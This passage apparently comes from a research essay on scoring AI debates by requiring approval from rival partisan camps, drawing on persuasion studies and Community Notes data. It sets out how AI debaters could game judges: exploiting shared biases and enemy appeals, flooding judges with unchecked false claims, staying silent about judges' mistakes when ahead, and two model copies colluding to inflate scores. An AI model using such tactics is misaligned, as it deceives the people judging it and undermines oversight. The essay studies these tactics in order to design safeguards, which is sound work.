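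Who gave the warning mattered less once both parties had come to see China as a threat. In a similar experiment with 3,335 partisans in September 2023, warnings about China raised support for tougher policies among Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts, whether the warnings came from Biden, Trump or nonpartisan experts. The parties still disliked each other as much as before. But a debater only needs both camps to vote for the same side, and the 2023 result suggests that they may do so while remaining hostile to each other.

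Agreement among policymakers also seems to help. *Us And Them* (Schwartz and Tierney, 2025) found that a vivid description of the threat from China did not reduce polarisation on its own, but did when readers also learned that policymakers agreed about the threat. The combination also made people more willing to violate norms on the use of force against China.

Appealing to a common enemy can backfire if people associate the speaker with the rival camp. Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022), in *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, offered 1,670 Democrats and Republicans extra pay for accurately estimating what share of recent immigrants had a college education. Each participant first read an article about Russia, Iran and China plotting against the United States, one about Fourth of July celebrations, or a neutral one. They then made an estimate, saw one from a supposed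 member of the other party, and could revise their own. Republicans who had read about the common enemy moved less towards the supposed Democrat's estimate than those who had read the neutral article. Democrats' behaviour did not change significantly.

Jahani and colleagues suggest that talk of an enemy can lead partisans to suspect the other party of siding with that enemy. The supposed partner in their experiment was a bot whose estimate was always about 50 points away from the participant's, so ignoring it was not necessarily a mistake. The experiment also measured trust in a rival partisan, not support for a speech that attacks the enemy.

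An AI debater belongs to no party, so it is more like Myrick's nonpartisan experts than like a president, unless judges infer a party from its position, for example by assuming that anyone who defends a carbon tax is a Green. A common-enemy appeal probably works best when both camps already dislike the target, and debaters can find such targets in the news. According to *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, both CNN and Fox News increasingly portrayed China as a threat between 2010 and 2020, although Fox focused more on the danger to the United States and CNN on the danger to other countries and international institutions.

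### Mistakes that voters of both parties make

A debater can exploit a factual mistake that both camps share without giving them a common enemy. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a series of papers and a book that the American public's beliefs about the economy differ systematically from those of economists. The public was more pessimistic, more suspicious of foreigners and business, and fonder of policies that create jobs for their own sake. Differences in income, education and ideology did not explain the gap. If ideology had explained it, one camp would be close to the economists and could block a verdict that relied on the other camp's mistake.

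*Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared a panel of 41 prominent economists of different political views with representative samples of about 1,000 American households. Across 19 policy questions, the shares of economists and households who agreed with a statement differed by an average of 35 percentage points.

| Statement | Economists who agreed | Public who agreed |
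|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy standards for cars | 93% | 23% |
| The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) left Americans better off on average | 95% | 46% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 11% | 76% |
| School vouchers would leave most students better off | 51% | 56% |

An average for the whole public doesn't prove that both parties share a belief. If the public consisted of two equal camps, 76 percent agreement on "Buy American" would mean that a majority of each camp agreed, since even if one camp were unanimous, 52 percent of the other would have to agree. But the roughly 64 percent who disagreed with the carbon tax statement could be everyone in one camp and only 28 percent of the other.

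Sapienza and Zingales also looked separately at Democrats who trusted markets, because their general political attitudes resembled the economists'. The average gap with the economists fell only from 35 to 30 points, so politics explains little of it, though this test covers only one party.

Some of the gap may not be error. Economists who prefer a carbon tax usually assume that the government will return the revenue fairly. When the researchers asked supporters of car standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to offset a gasoline tax by cutting other taxes, only 17 percent said yes. Of the rest, 51 percent said they did not trust the government to return the money, and 14 percent said they did not trust experts. A Rural judge who rejects the speech about the rebate on those grounds may understand the economics but expect the government not to return the money.

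Question wording also contributed to the gap between economists and the public. The online appendix to Sapienza and Zingales's article shows that the economists' question about vouchers specified that students could spend the money at any public or private school, while the public's did not. Economists may also read questions more literally. In their survey, 92 percent agreed that the 2009 stimulus package had lowered unemployment, but only 53 percent agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. The public's figures were 46 and 43 percent, perhaps because people treated the two questions as the same. The economists were not unanimous on everything, since 31 percent were uncertain or had no opinion about "Buy American" rules.

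The 35 points therefore measure disagreement, and nobody knows how much of it is error. A debate organiser shouldn't assume a verdict is wrong just because economists would have voted the other way, particularly if the question is partly about who should bear a cost.

Where the public is mistaken, a debater will persuade few people by citing expert opinion. Telling people that nearly all economists favoured a carbon tax over car standards raised support for the tax from 23 to 26 percent. A similar statement about NAFTA raised agreement from 46 to 51 percent. Agreement that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55 to 42 percent after a similar statement, although the economists were unanimous.

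A full debate gives judges reasons as well as a headcount, and can do better than a headcount alone. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, reading a debate more than doubled accuracy among people who began with a false general belief. But they were still wrong about 56 percent of the time, so if both camps consisted of such judges, the wrong side would win a majority of each.

### Claims that nobody checks

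Some persuasive devices exploit weaknesses that have little to do with politics. Liu and colleagues added padding, jargon and fallacies to debates about detective stories, and these swayed readers who had no side to support. AI judges comparing two answers can also favor one because it is assertive or flattering. Whether such a device passes a cross-camp rule depends on whether it works about equally well in every camp.

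A debater may be able to win both camps by making many factual claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on British policy, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and its advantage over human persuaders held across nearly all the political and demographic groups they examined. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in how far listeners' opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent.

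Listeners were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Emphatic language does not seem to explain the AI's success, since the AI used fewer intensifying words than people did.

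The number of claims may not fully explain the AI's advantage. The limits on speed and length that removed this advantage cut the AI to about 12 claims per conversation, but they also changed other things. Elite debaters who received coaching made 54 percent more claims than before without becoming significantly more persuasive.

An opponent could point out the false claims, but refuting a claim usually takes more words than making it. If both debaters have the same word limit, one who makes 37 claims can expect most of them to go unanswered. The opponent may do better by making 37 claims of its own. The two sets might roughly cancel out in the vote and leave the judges with little idea which of the 74 claims to believe.

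Organisers could instead have someone outside the debate check a random sample of claims, and a debater caught making a false one would lose the debate or a large number of points. If 4 of 37 claims are false, checking 10 at random finds at least one false claim 73 percent of the time, and checking 5 does so 46 percent of the time. This requires claims that someone can check, and it would miss a speech that misleads through true but irrelevant facts. Limiting the number of claims would make checking easier but would leave out some useful information.

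### When the opponent would rather keep quiet

Debate guards against shared errors mainly because they usually hurt one side's case. If judges wrongly think the revenue from a carbon tax will go abroad, the debater defending the tax has a reason to correct them, although telling judges they are wrong can also lose their votes.

Suppose again that 70 percent of each camp holds the mistaken belief: 50 percent support the rival, and 20 percent support the tax anyway, for other reasons. The 30 percent who don't hold the belief also support the tax, so the debater defending it starts with half of each camp. If a correction wins over a tenth of the rival's supporters, the debater gains 5 points. The correction does harm overall only if it drives away more than 5 points from the mistaken supporters of the tax, or a quarter of them.

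Now suppose 50 of the 70 points support the tax despite the mistake and the other 20 support the rival. The debater defending the tax leads with 80 percent. Winning over a tenth of the rival's supporters would gain it 2 points, but it would lose more than that if it offended over 4 percent of its own mistaken supporters. So a debater has good reason to correct a mistake that is making it lose, but may prefer not to mention the mistake if it is winning anyway.

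Requiring a majority in each camp changes these incentives. A debater who is behind can force a stalemate by correcting the mistake in only one camp, so it can concentrate on the camp that is easier to convince. A debater who is ahead has to be more careful, because a correction that offends either camp enough can turn a win into a stalemate. The leading debater might even go along with the mistake, for example by promising a law to keep the revenue at home when nobody had planned to send it abroad.

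Enemy appeals are harder to expose because both sides can use them. One debater can say that foreign oil companies oppose the tax, and the other that the tax would give the market to foreign manufacturers. Each may gain more by linking its rival to foreigners than by explaining that nationality is irrelevant. A debater who does object may seem to be defending the enemy, and a rival can easily make that accusation when the debater argues that an unpopular company has a point.

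Organisers could still give debaters a reason to object by moving points from a debater who makes a shared-bias appeal to the opponent who identifies it. If organisers awarded new points instead, two copies of the same model could raise their combined score by having one plant obvious appeals for the other to identify.

Debaters should also lose points for false accusations. If a successful objection earns 1 point and a rejected one loses 3, a debater should expect to gain from objecting only when it thinks the objection has more than a 75 percent chance of success. The people who decide whether an objection succeeds should be less likely than the panel's judges to hold the disputed belief, because 70 percent of those judges may hold it.

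### Finding judges who do not share the bias

Sorting judges by something other than party can expose a mistake that is equally common in both parties. If organisers put everyone who believes the carbon tax revenue would go abroad in one camp and everyone else in another, a speech that relies on that belief might win the first camp and lose the second. Sorting judges by trust in institutions could similarly expose errors about public health. However, organisers have to suspect a mistake before they can sort by it, and re-sorting doesn't help if every judge is wrong. Even when it works, usually neither debater wins both camps, because the believers can reject the correct answer too.

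Judges from other countries may not share a national enemy or a mistaken belief about a local law. A Canadian would probably be less impressed than an American by an appeal to "Buy American". But Canadians have their own interest in that policy, and judges from a country under attack may be biased in the opposite direction. Foreigners also know less about local conditions, and a Rural household might reasonably ask why foreigners should have a say in its heating bill. Foreign judges probably offer little protection against a flood of claims, because they are likely to share the weakness it exploits. Camps of AI personas built on a single model probably don't offer much either, because assigning them different parties doesn't give them different blind spots.

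Expert judges would often disagree with both camps, as the economists did, but giving them a camp of their own can only prevent a wrong verdict, not produce a right one. Suppose a win requires a majority in all three camps, and the side relying on a mistake wins 70 percent of Greens, 70 percent of Rurals and 7 percent of economists. The economists block that side, but the correct side cannot win either, because it has 93 percent of economists but only 30 percent of each of the other camps.

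They would also have a veto over questions of value, on which they have no special authority. The economists studied by Sapienza and Zingales gave much more liberal answers than the public on general political questions and trusted both government and markets more. A Rural camp could fairly suspect that such a panel shared the Green camp's politics and differed only in having better credentials.

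Another proposal would let a debater overwrite a small fraction of the judge's answers. This seems suited to correcting a single mistake that both camps share, but a debater who already knows the question can use every overwrite on the few facts that decide it. The debater could then defeat a true claim that depends on one fact as easily as a false one.

Foreign judges and experts are probably more useful as a check than as voters. Organisers could show them the same debate, leave their votes out of the score, and look for arguments that win both home camps but fail with these outsiders. Experts could then rule on the specific factual claims in those arguments, such as where the tax revenue would go, and publish their reasons, while the home camps would still decide questions of value, such as who ought to pay.

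## Does the rule reward bland positions?

A cross-camp rule favours easy topics and can pull debaters towards middle positions, but the evidence that it favours vague wording is mixed. People might call any of these bland, but each can occur without the others. A note warning that a cryptocurrency giveaway is a scam covers an easy topic but can be worded exactly. A carbon tax of €50 a tonne may be a middle position, but it is as precise as a tax of €100. A speaker with any view of the tax could still say something vague, such as "We need a balanced way forward on climate".

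People who work on bridging have worried about blandness for years. Ovadya and Thorburn suggested that rewarding approval from diverse groups might encourage shallow content such as cat memes. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* warns that bridging systems built on language models may promote generic text that appeals to everyone but has little substance.

### Easy topics

X publishes notes on some subjects far more often than on others. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes by keyword and worked out what share of each group X had published. These are seven of their ten subjects:

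| Subject | Notes in the sample | Share published |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,183 | 22.2% |
| COVID and vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0% |
| Climate | 12,247 | 8.7% |
| Elections | 127,544 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 26,955 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% |

The rate for all notes was 10.85 percent. Raters on both sides recognise a scam as harmful, but they often disagree about what is misleading in a post about an election. The keywords matched only 21 percent of notes and worked best in English, so the table is less informative about other languages.

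Andreou and Sirivianos also compared the vocabulary of published notes that barely divided left and right with that of published notes that strongly divided them. Words most typical of the less divisive notes included "scam", "ethereum", "giveaway" and "airdrop" (a free handout of cryptocurrency). This fits their view that a note's chance of winning over both camps depends mainly on its subject. They did not test wording or tone, so we cannot tell from their data whether a mild note about immigration does better than a blunt one. They found 17,926 raters with strong leanings whose own notes were near the middle of the scale, but these people may have written carefully or just picked easy subjects.

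Neutral wording does not guarantee success on a hard subject. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, built an AI note writer for the 2026 US midterms. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she reports that accurate, neutrally worded corrections may still fail to win over enough raters.

The low publication rates do not seem to have driven volunteers away from politics. The sample contains 58 percent more notes about elections than about scams. But X published roughly 21,900 of the scam notes and only 9,400 of the election notes, so readers saw a much less political selection than the volunteers wrote. The think tank ISD found a similar tilt in *The trust consensus paradox*, where about half of the notes on roughly 27,000 posts concerned soft news, such as culture and lifestyle.

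Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with its own version of Community Notes. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 3.0 percent of those on Instagram and 20.5 percent of those on X. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and labels twice as many posts a day as its professional fact-checkers did. Both companies look for agreement across viewpoints, so the rule alone cannot explain the gap. Meta's volunteers may be interested in different posts.

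Debate organisers usually set the question, so a debater cannot switch from immigration to cryptocurrency, but it can still choose what to emphasise. A debater defending the carbon tax might talk mostly about catching companies that cheat on their emissions reports, which both camps support, and hardly mention who pays.

Allowing debates to end without a winner also tempts organisers to choose easy questions, because these will produce more verdicts. A debate series that avoids immigration will look more successful than one that includes it, so comparisons between scoring rules should use the same questions.

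### Middle positions

The median voter argument explains why competitors might move to the centre. The economist Duncan Black set it out in 1948, and Anthony Downs later applied it to political parties. Suppose two candidates each choose a position on a single scale, and every voter picks the nearer candidate. A candidate who moves towards the other keeps the voters on their own side and gains some of those in between. Both candidates therefore end up at the median, the point with half of the voters on each side. The argument assumes that one scale captures the whole disagreement, that voters like a position less the further it is from their favourite, and that candidates care only about winning.

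This question applies most directly when debaters choose their own answers, as they did in the original proposal for AI debate. For example, each debater might be free to propose any rate of carbon tax. The sixty Greens' favourite rates are spread evenly from €40 to €100 a tonne, and the forty Rurals' from €0 to €60. Each judge votes for the proposal nearer to their favourite rate.

| Rule | Rates that no rival proposal can beat |
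|---|---|
| Pooled | €54 |
| Max-min with a forced vote | €50 |
| Majority required in each camp | Anything from €30 to €70 |

Under the pooled rule, the winning rate is €54 because half the panel, 36 Rurals and 14 Greens, wants less than that. Max-min with a forced vote gives the camps equal weight, which moves the winning rate to €50. So the pooled rule also rewards the middle, and the cross-camp rule only changes where the middle is. The gap between the two rates grows when one camp is much larger. With 90 Greens and 10 Rurals, the pooled rate would rise to about €67, while the max-min rate would stay at €50.

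Requiring a majority in each camp weakens the pull towards the centre. Suppose the median Green wants a rate of €70 and the median Rural wants €30. A debater who proposes €65 cannot lose, because most Rurals prefer €65 to anything higher and most Greens prefer it to anything lower. This holds for every rate between €30 and €70, so debaters can take quite different positions without risking a loss, though neither can win if both stay in that range.

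A debater with an assigned answer cannot switch sides, but it can soften its position if the question allows it. Suppose the question is whether to adopt a carbon tax, with no rate specified, and the opponent must defend having no tax. Judges again vote for whichever option is closer to their preferred rate.

| Tax the debater defends | Greens in favour | Rurals in favour |
|---|---|---|
| €80 | 100% | 33% |
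| €50 | 100% | 58% |
| €20 | 100% | 83% |

The debater does best by defending a token tax of a few euros, which nearly everyone in this example prefers to no tax. This position is as close to the opponent's as the debater can get while still technically defending a tax, and it is not the middle of the judges' views. In practice, some Greens might think a token tax is worse than none, which would limit how low the debater could set the tax.

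If the question fixes the rate, the debater can only concede points. It might admit that the tax would hurt people with long drives before explaining the rebate. Such an admission can be honest and useful to judges. Conceding becomes a problem when the debater gives up so much that the judges no longer hear a case for its assigned answer.

Softening a position can remove a policy altogether, as it did in one AI-written consensus statement from Bakker and colleagues. They asked three people whether to lower speed limits on roads. One wanted lower limits, another wanted some reductions in built-up areas, and the third was mostly content with the current limits. The AI's statement called the current limits appropriate and asked for stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of driving too fast. It left out any reduction, although two of the three had asked for one in some form.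 The researchers picked this example at random from their results on divisive questions, but it is only one case, and the system chose the statement by predicted average agreement, not by the predicted agreement of the least satisfied person.

### Vague wording

Vague statements are easier to agree on because each camp can read its own view into them. Konya and colleagues saw this in their dialogues with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. After holding separate sessions with each group, they listed "independence" as a shared vision, though it meant two democratic countries with security and economic cooperation to Israeli Jews and an independent Palestinian state to Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. The researchers cautioned that such labels captured only an abstract similarity, and they suspect that ranking by agreement alone naturally favors bland statements.

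In the final votes, however, specific statements also won strong support in every group. A call to condemn violence and promote human dignity had at least 93 percent support in each group, and a demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages had 92 percent. A call to end the occupation and settlement expansion had less support, at 84 percent. These figures probably understate how much support a statement loses by being specific, because the organisers had already screened the ideas for broad support.

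More precise wording can make a statement easier to accept. Israeli participants in the same project had said they would not accept the other side justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed this, some worried that it would stop people from discussing why the attack happened. The group resolved the problem by separating "justification", a claim that the attack was morally right, from "explanation", a neutral account of its causes.

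Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, measured specificity directly. They asked 44 students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favour domestic workers over foreign ones. An AI model predicted how strongly each of 90 previously interviewed people would support a draft, and the students whose drafts had the most predicted support earned a $50 bonus. Some students could also listen to clips of interviewees explaining their views, while others saw only the predicted levels of support.

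Both groups of students raised predicted support from about 50 percent to between 70 and 75 percent. The researchers then rated specificity from 0 to 3, where 0 means no clear stance, 1 a general direction, 2 one specified detail such as a wage level, and 3 several details that depend on each other. Students who heard the clips averaged 1.68 and those who saw only numbers averaged 1.57, a difference that could easily be chance. On a broader measure of quality, which also counted reasons and attention to other views, the students who heard the clips scored 0.46 out of 1 and the others 0.35 (p = 0.053). The text from the students who saw only numbers was therefore probably worse, even though it matched the other group's predicted support.

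In later interviews, one of those students described adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself" to win broader support. This is direct evidence that seeking approval can lead people to write vaguely. But the bonus applied to everyone, so the experiment does not show how specific the drafts would have been without it. The experiment also pooled support across all 90 people, so a reward for winning support across camps might have had a different effect.

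AI writers may tend toward abstract language on their own. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of people and AI agents describe an ambiguous shape repeatedly until their descriptions converged. When agents made up an eighth of the group, the shared descriptions used concrete words such as "rabbit" and "sit". When agents made up three quarters, the groups spoke of triangles and squares. The researchers' concreteness score fell from 2.99 to 2.72, and the number of ideas per unit of text fell by about 2 percent.

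These measures are a poor guide to political vagueness, since "triangle" scores as more abstract than "rabbit" but is an exact word for part of a shape. The groups also didn't contain rival camps. Still, the experiment suggests that AI debaters might sound alike and rather abstract under any scoring rule, so organisers would need to compare a cross-camp rule with another rule before blaming it for blandness.

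*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that informative writing can win approval across camps. A Supernote is an AI-written note that merges several notes by volunteers. For each post, a language model wrote 100 drafts. A second model, trained on 2.1 million real ratings, predicted how a random jury of Community Notes raters would judge them. The system discarded drafts that contained opinions, speculation or new links, then chose the one with the highest predicted Community Notes score.

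Forty-two Americans, half on the left and half on the right, compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. They preferred the Supernote 75.2 percent of the time and rated it higher for context, coverage, sources and clarity. One Supernote concerned a claim that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. It combined one volunteer's point that the president lacked the authority with another's that his administration was trying to keep medical debt out of credit reports. The merged note was more acceptable partly because it contained more information.

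In a follow-up, participants preferred the chosen draft to a randomly selected draft 61.5 percent of the time, so selecting for cross-camp approval helped beyond merging alone. However, De and colleagues asked for people's impressions of coverage and did not measure specificity. They also tested only posts for which their model predicted that the Supernote would beat the existing notes and pass the publication threshold of 0.40. In the experiment, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the best existing notes 0.24, so the model had overestimated the Supernotes' scores.

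Notes that win approval from a range of raters can also be uninformative, and they do not always check a fact. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (2026), Alexios Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the 2026 midterms and used an AI model to pick out the 1,669 about US politics. Mantzarlis found that some of these corrected politicians' claims, but many gave unnecessary context or opinions. The study had no comparison set chosen by majority vote, so it does not show that Meta's rule favoured such notes.

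Raters on X most often criticized AI-written notes as unnecessary, according to *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X’s Community Notes Platform*, a study by R Street, an American think tank. The study attributes this to software that tries to correct posts containing no factual claim. Despite these complaints, AI notes made up a larger share of the notes shown (13.9 percent) than of the notes written (7.4 percent).

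### When the evidence supports only a modest claim

A debater who makes a modest claim may be reporting the evidence accurately. Suppose the best studies suggest that a carbon tax would cut emissions by 5 to 15 percent. A debater who gives that range makes a modest claim, but also a specific one, because a cut of 2 percent would prove it wrong. "The tax may help" is just as modest, but almost no result could contradict it.

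*Generics in science communication* (2026) compared three ways of writing up a scientific finding. For a carbon tax, these would be "carbon taxes cut emissions", "the tax cut emissions in the countries studied" and "carbon taxes might cut emissions". Participants found past-tense conclusions like the second more credible than sweeping ones like the first, but they found conclusions hedged with words such as "might" less credible than the sweeping ones. If judges react the same way, a debater gains by limiting a claim to what a study found and loses by making it vaguer. But the participants were rating scientific conclusions, and judges may treat political claims differently.

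Other evidence suggests that broad approval goes with better conduct. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) cites a 2020 internal Facebook study, which found that comments engaging a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher in quality than those engaging a uniform one. But the signs of quality included respectful language and less engagement with bullying, so the study is better evidence about civility than about how informative the comments were. Careful sourcing avoids the penalty for biased sources but seems to earn little reward. In the data that Solovev and Pröllochs analysed, sources without a clear leaning raised perceived helpfulness by only about 0.3 percentage points.

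A debater may say little because the evidence is weak or because it is avoiding annoying anyone, and a vote count doesn't show which. To find out, someone has to compare the strength of the claim with the strength of the evidence. If strong studies find a large effect and a debater mentions only "some benefits", its caution misleads the judges.

### Making vagueness costly

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) points out that critics of AI mediators have argued that endorsement alone is not enough to measure the quality of deliberation. Konya and colleagues want automated measures of concreteness alongside approval, and Ravi and colleagues suggest scoring a draft's quality as well as its support.

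The simplest precaution is to set a specific debate question. If a question about a tax states the rate, the starting date and how the revenue will be used, a debater can't win by defending a token tax. Organisers could also let each debater ask the other a few questions that must be answered with a number, a date or a yes or no. A debater could then gain votes by showing that its rival is avoiding a question.

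Requiring a minimum level of specificity would go further. Organisers might require a score of at least 2 on Ravi and colleagues' scale, so that every speech commits to at least one detail. An AI model could do the scoring cheaply. On a trial set of 12 drafts, agreement between the model's specificity scores and those of two human coders was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. But a debater might meet the requirement by inventing precise figures, such as a promised cut of 11.3 percent that no study supports, so speeches would also need fact-checking.

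Giving extra credit for specificity is riskier than setting a minimum. Suppose organisers multiply a speech's approval in its weaker camp by its specificity score, then divide by 3. A vague speech with 80 percent approval and a score of 1 would get 27 points, while the evidence-based speech for the carbon tax, with 55 percent approval and a score of 3, would get 55, as intended. But a speech with a score of 3 and only 30 percent approval would get 30 points, beating the vague speech even though most of one camp had rejected it. A minimum avoids this because only approval counts among the speeches that pass it.

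Organisers could instead reward debaters for what judges learn. They would have to test the judges rather than ask whether they feel informed, since people in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments were as likely to feel informed by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones. Judges might estimate what a typical household would pay after the rebate, once before the debate and again afterwards. Such a test works only for questions with known answers, and debaters who knew the questions in advance could drill judges on those facts and neglect everything else.

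Scoring claims one at a time encourages debaters to stick to safe ones, such as "We all want our children to breathe clean air", which 95 percent of each camp might accept even though it does not support the tax. To prevent this, organisers could ask judges whether they accept each claim and whether it gives a reason to choose the debater's answer, then count only those who say yes to both. If just 5 percent of each camp thought the clean air claim was a reason to adopt the tax, it would score no more than 5. *World's First AI Community Note* describes a related filter in an AI note writer developed by nathanpmyoung, which checks whether a note makes a significant correction before the system submits it.

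Partisan judges might deny that anything the other side says is relevant, so organisers could also have them rank each debater's arguments by importance. Konya and colleagues asked peacebuilders to both vote on and rank a set of demands to world leaders. A first place earned one point, a second half a point, a third a third of a point, and so on. The ceasefire and hostage demand and the demand to recognise both sides' trauma had almost the same approval, at 92 and 90 percent, but the first scored 0.88 in the ranking and the second only 0.27. However, the peacebuilders had no reason to want any of the demands to fail, whereas a judge who opposed the carbon tax could hurt its defender by ranking the weakest argument first.

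## What happens when the evidence favours one camp?

When the evidence clearly supports one camp, a cross-camp rule will often fail to endorse the right answer, because the other camp can block it. On X, many true corrections of political claims never appear, though partisan raters are only part of the reason. A debate may do better, but only if it persuades most judges in the reluctant camp, and the evidence that it can is mixed. Sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims were right more often than not even before the debate, and somewhat more often after it. Judges who began with a false belief about a new technology were still usually wrong afterwards.

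### Two kinds of error

Requiring approval from both camps reduces the chance of endorsing a false claim but increases the chance of failing to endorse a true one.

Suppose volunteers write 100 true corrections, 70 to false claims that Greens like to repeat and 30 to false claims that Rurals like to repeat. Each camp accepts every correction to the other camp's claims but only a fifth of the corrections to its own.

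| Camp that dislikes the correction | True corrections | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 70 | 14 | 56 |
| Rurals | 30 | 6 | 24 |

The rule treats the camps identically, since each blocks 80 percent of the corrections it dislikes. But it leaves 56 Green errors uncorrected and only 24 Rural ones, because the Greens made more errors to begin with.

Suppose volunteers also write 40 false corrections, each of which pleases one camp, and the other camp accepts one in twenty of them. The rule then publishes two false corrections and 20 true ones. This gives a high accuracy rate of 91 percent, but the rule leaves out 80 of the 100 true corrections.

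The published corrections are also a poor guide to which camp makes more errors. If Greens accepted 10% of the corrections they disliked and Rurals accepted 40%, the rule would publish 7 corrections of Green claims and 12 of Rural ones. Rurals would seem to have made more errors than Greens, when they had actually made fewer than half as many.

Debates with a no-verdict option work the same way. If the evidence supported the Rural side in 70 debates and the Green side in 30, and the camp it went against was persuaded in a fifth of each group, the Rural side would win 14, the Green side would win 6, and 80 would end without a winner.

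### How accurate are the notes that X publishes?

There is less evidence about the accuracy of published notes than about how many never appear. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which politically balanced groups of ordinary people identified misinformation about as accurately as professional fact-checkers. This result is encouraging, but it does not show that a cross-camp rule adds anything, because a balanced group might do equally well with a majority vote. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), mentions studies in which notes helped to dispel some falsehoods, including vaccine misinformation.

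Some notes are false. CJR, an American journalism magazine, described one that wrongly disputed the origin of a video from a "No Kings" protest in October, and people accused the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation. An editor at NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, told the magazine that inaccurate notes had appeared before. But the note about the protest video spread as a screenshot before raters had finished judging it, so the scoring rule had not approved it. A debater's false claim could similarly spread from a public transcript, whatever the judges eventually decided.

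### What goes uncorrected

In October 2026 NewsGuard examined posts on X that spread false claims about the coming US midterm elections, and reported that 93.1 percent had no note. The Straits Times reports that 13 posts had notes, which implies a sample of 188 or 189. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that posts spreading 23 of the 27 false claims had no notes. Elon Musk, who owns X, had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of his posts promoting them carried a note.

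That is a small sample, and NewsGuard chose posts that repeated claims it had already judged false, so the figure is not an estimate for all false election posts on X. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) points out that AFP's report of the finding gave no sample size, dates or method of calculation. The percentage also does not show why the notes were missing. Perhaps nobody wrote them, too few people rated them, or raters in one camp rejected them. Only the last would be a drawback of requiring agreement between camps.

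An older study is more informative because it covered posts for which someone had written an accurate note. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online speech, sampled 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US elections. Fortune (2024) reported that X did not display the accurate notes on 209 of them, or 74 percent. CCDH (2024) blamed the consensus requirement and argued that notes "fail precisely where they are needed most". But X may not have displayed some of these notes simply because too few people had rated them.

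A rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026 shows more clearly how the consensus requirement works. Posts claimed that an update of 24,000 votes had included none for the candidate Spencer Pratt. The rumour began with a screenshot of the Associated Press website, taken while the agency was updating its count. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the allegations. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta counts about fifty notes that tried to correct the claim. X published none of them, because raters could not agree even on facts that anyone could verify. A shortage of willing writers cannot explain this failure, although one case is too few to establish how common such failures are.

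Other low figures have more to do with what volunteers choose to write about. Poynter (2024), an American journalism institute, found that fewer than 6 percent of roughly 15,000 notes from the three days before the 2024 US election reached helpful status. But only about 13 percent of the notes concerned the election, and one highly rated note discussed whether French has a word for "toes".

Corrections on social media are also slow. ISD reports in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* that only 10 percent of the widely shared false claims it sampled about Hurricanes Helene and Milton received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear. Delay would matter much less in a debate, because the judges hear the reply before they vote.

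Some true corrections fail because they are incomplete. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) compared the reasons raters gave for marking notes on X unhelpful with how difficult each claim was to check. On harder claims, raters complained more often that a note missed key points, but no more often that it was incorrect, biased or poorly sourced. A debater has more space than the writer of a short note, and can fill a gap once the opponent or a judge points it out. So debate may remove some of the reasons true corrections fail on X, even if it cannot remove partisan resistance.

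### Which side's errors are left standing?

None of these samples shows which party's false claims most often escape correction, but *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) suggests how an imbalance could arise. It found that raters on a note's own side tended to approve of it whether it cited left-leaning, right-leaning or unbiased websites, while raters from the other side tended to mark down notes that cited left-leaning sites.

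If corrections of one party's claims depend more on those sites, they will be less likely to pass, even when they are accurate. A debater could avoid part of this penalty by citing a court record or an official count instead of a newspaper report. But sometimes only the newspaper has investigated. DiResta's note-writing program has to rely on journalists and fact-checkers because many government websites block automated visitors.

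The researchers also recalculated the notes' scores without raters from the other side. Scores rose most for notes that X had displayed and later withdrawn, so these raters had helped to remove them. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the notes were accurate. Hostile raters can block a true correction, but they may also be the only people motivated to find a flaw.

### COVID-19 debates before two camps

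In the COVID-19 debates run by Rahman and colleagues, the sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines did not work. The researchers chose 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers.

Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, and the judge could question them in each round. The debaters drew on web pages that included reliable sources and misinformation, so the side defending a false claim also had something to cite. Judges could not read the sources. In a comparison condition, a single copy of GPT-4o advised the judge and argued for the right answer half the time. Each condition produced 448 sessions.

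| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before adviser | Right after adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
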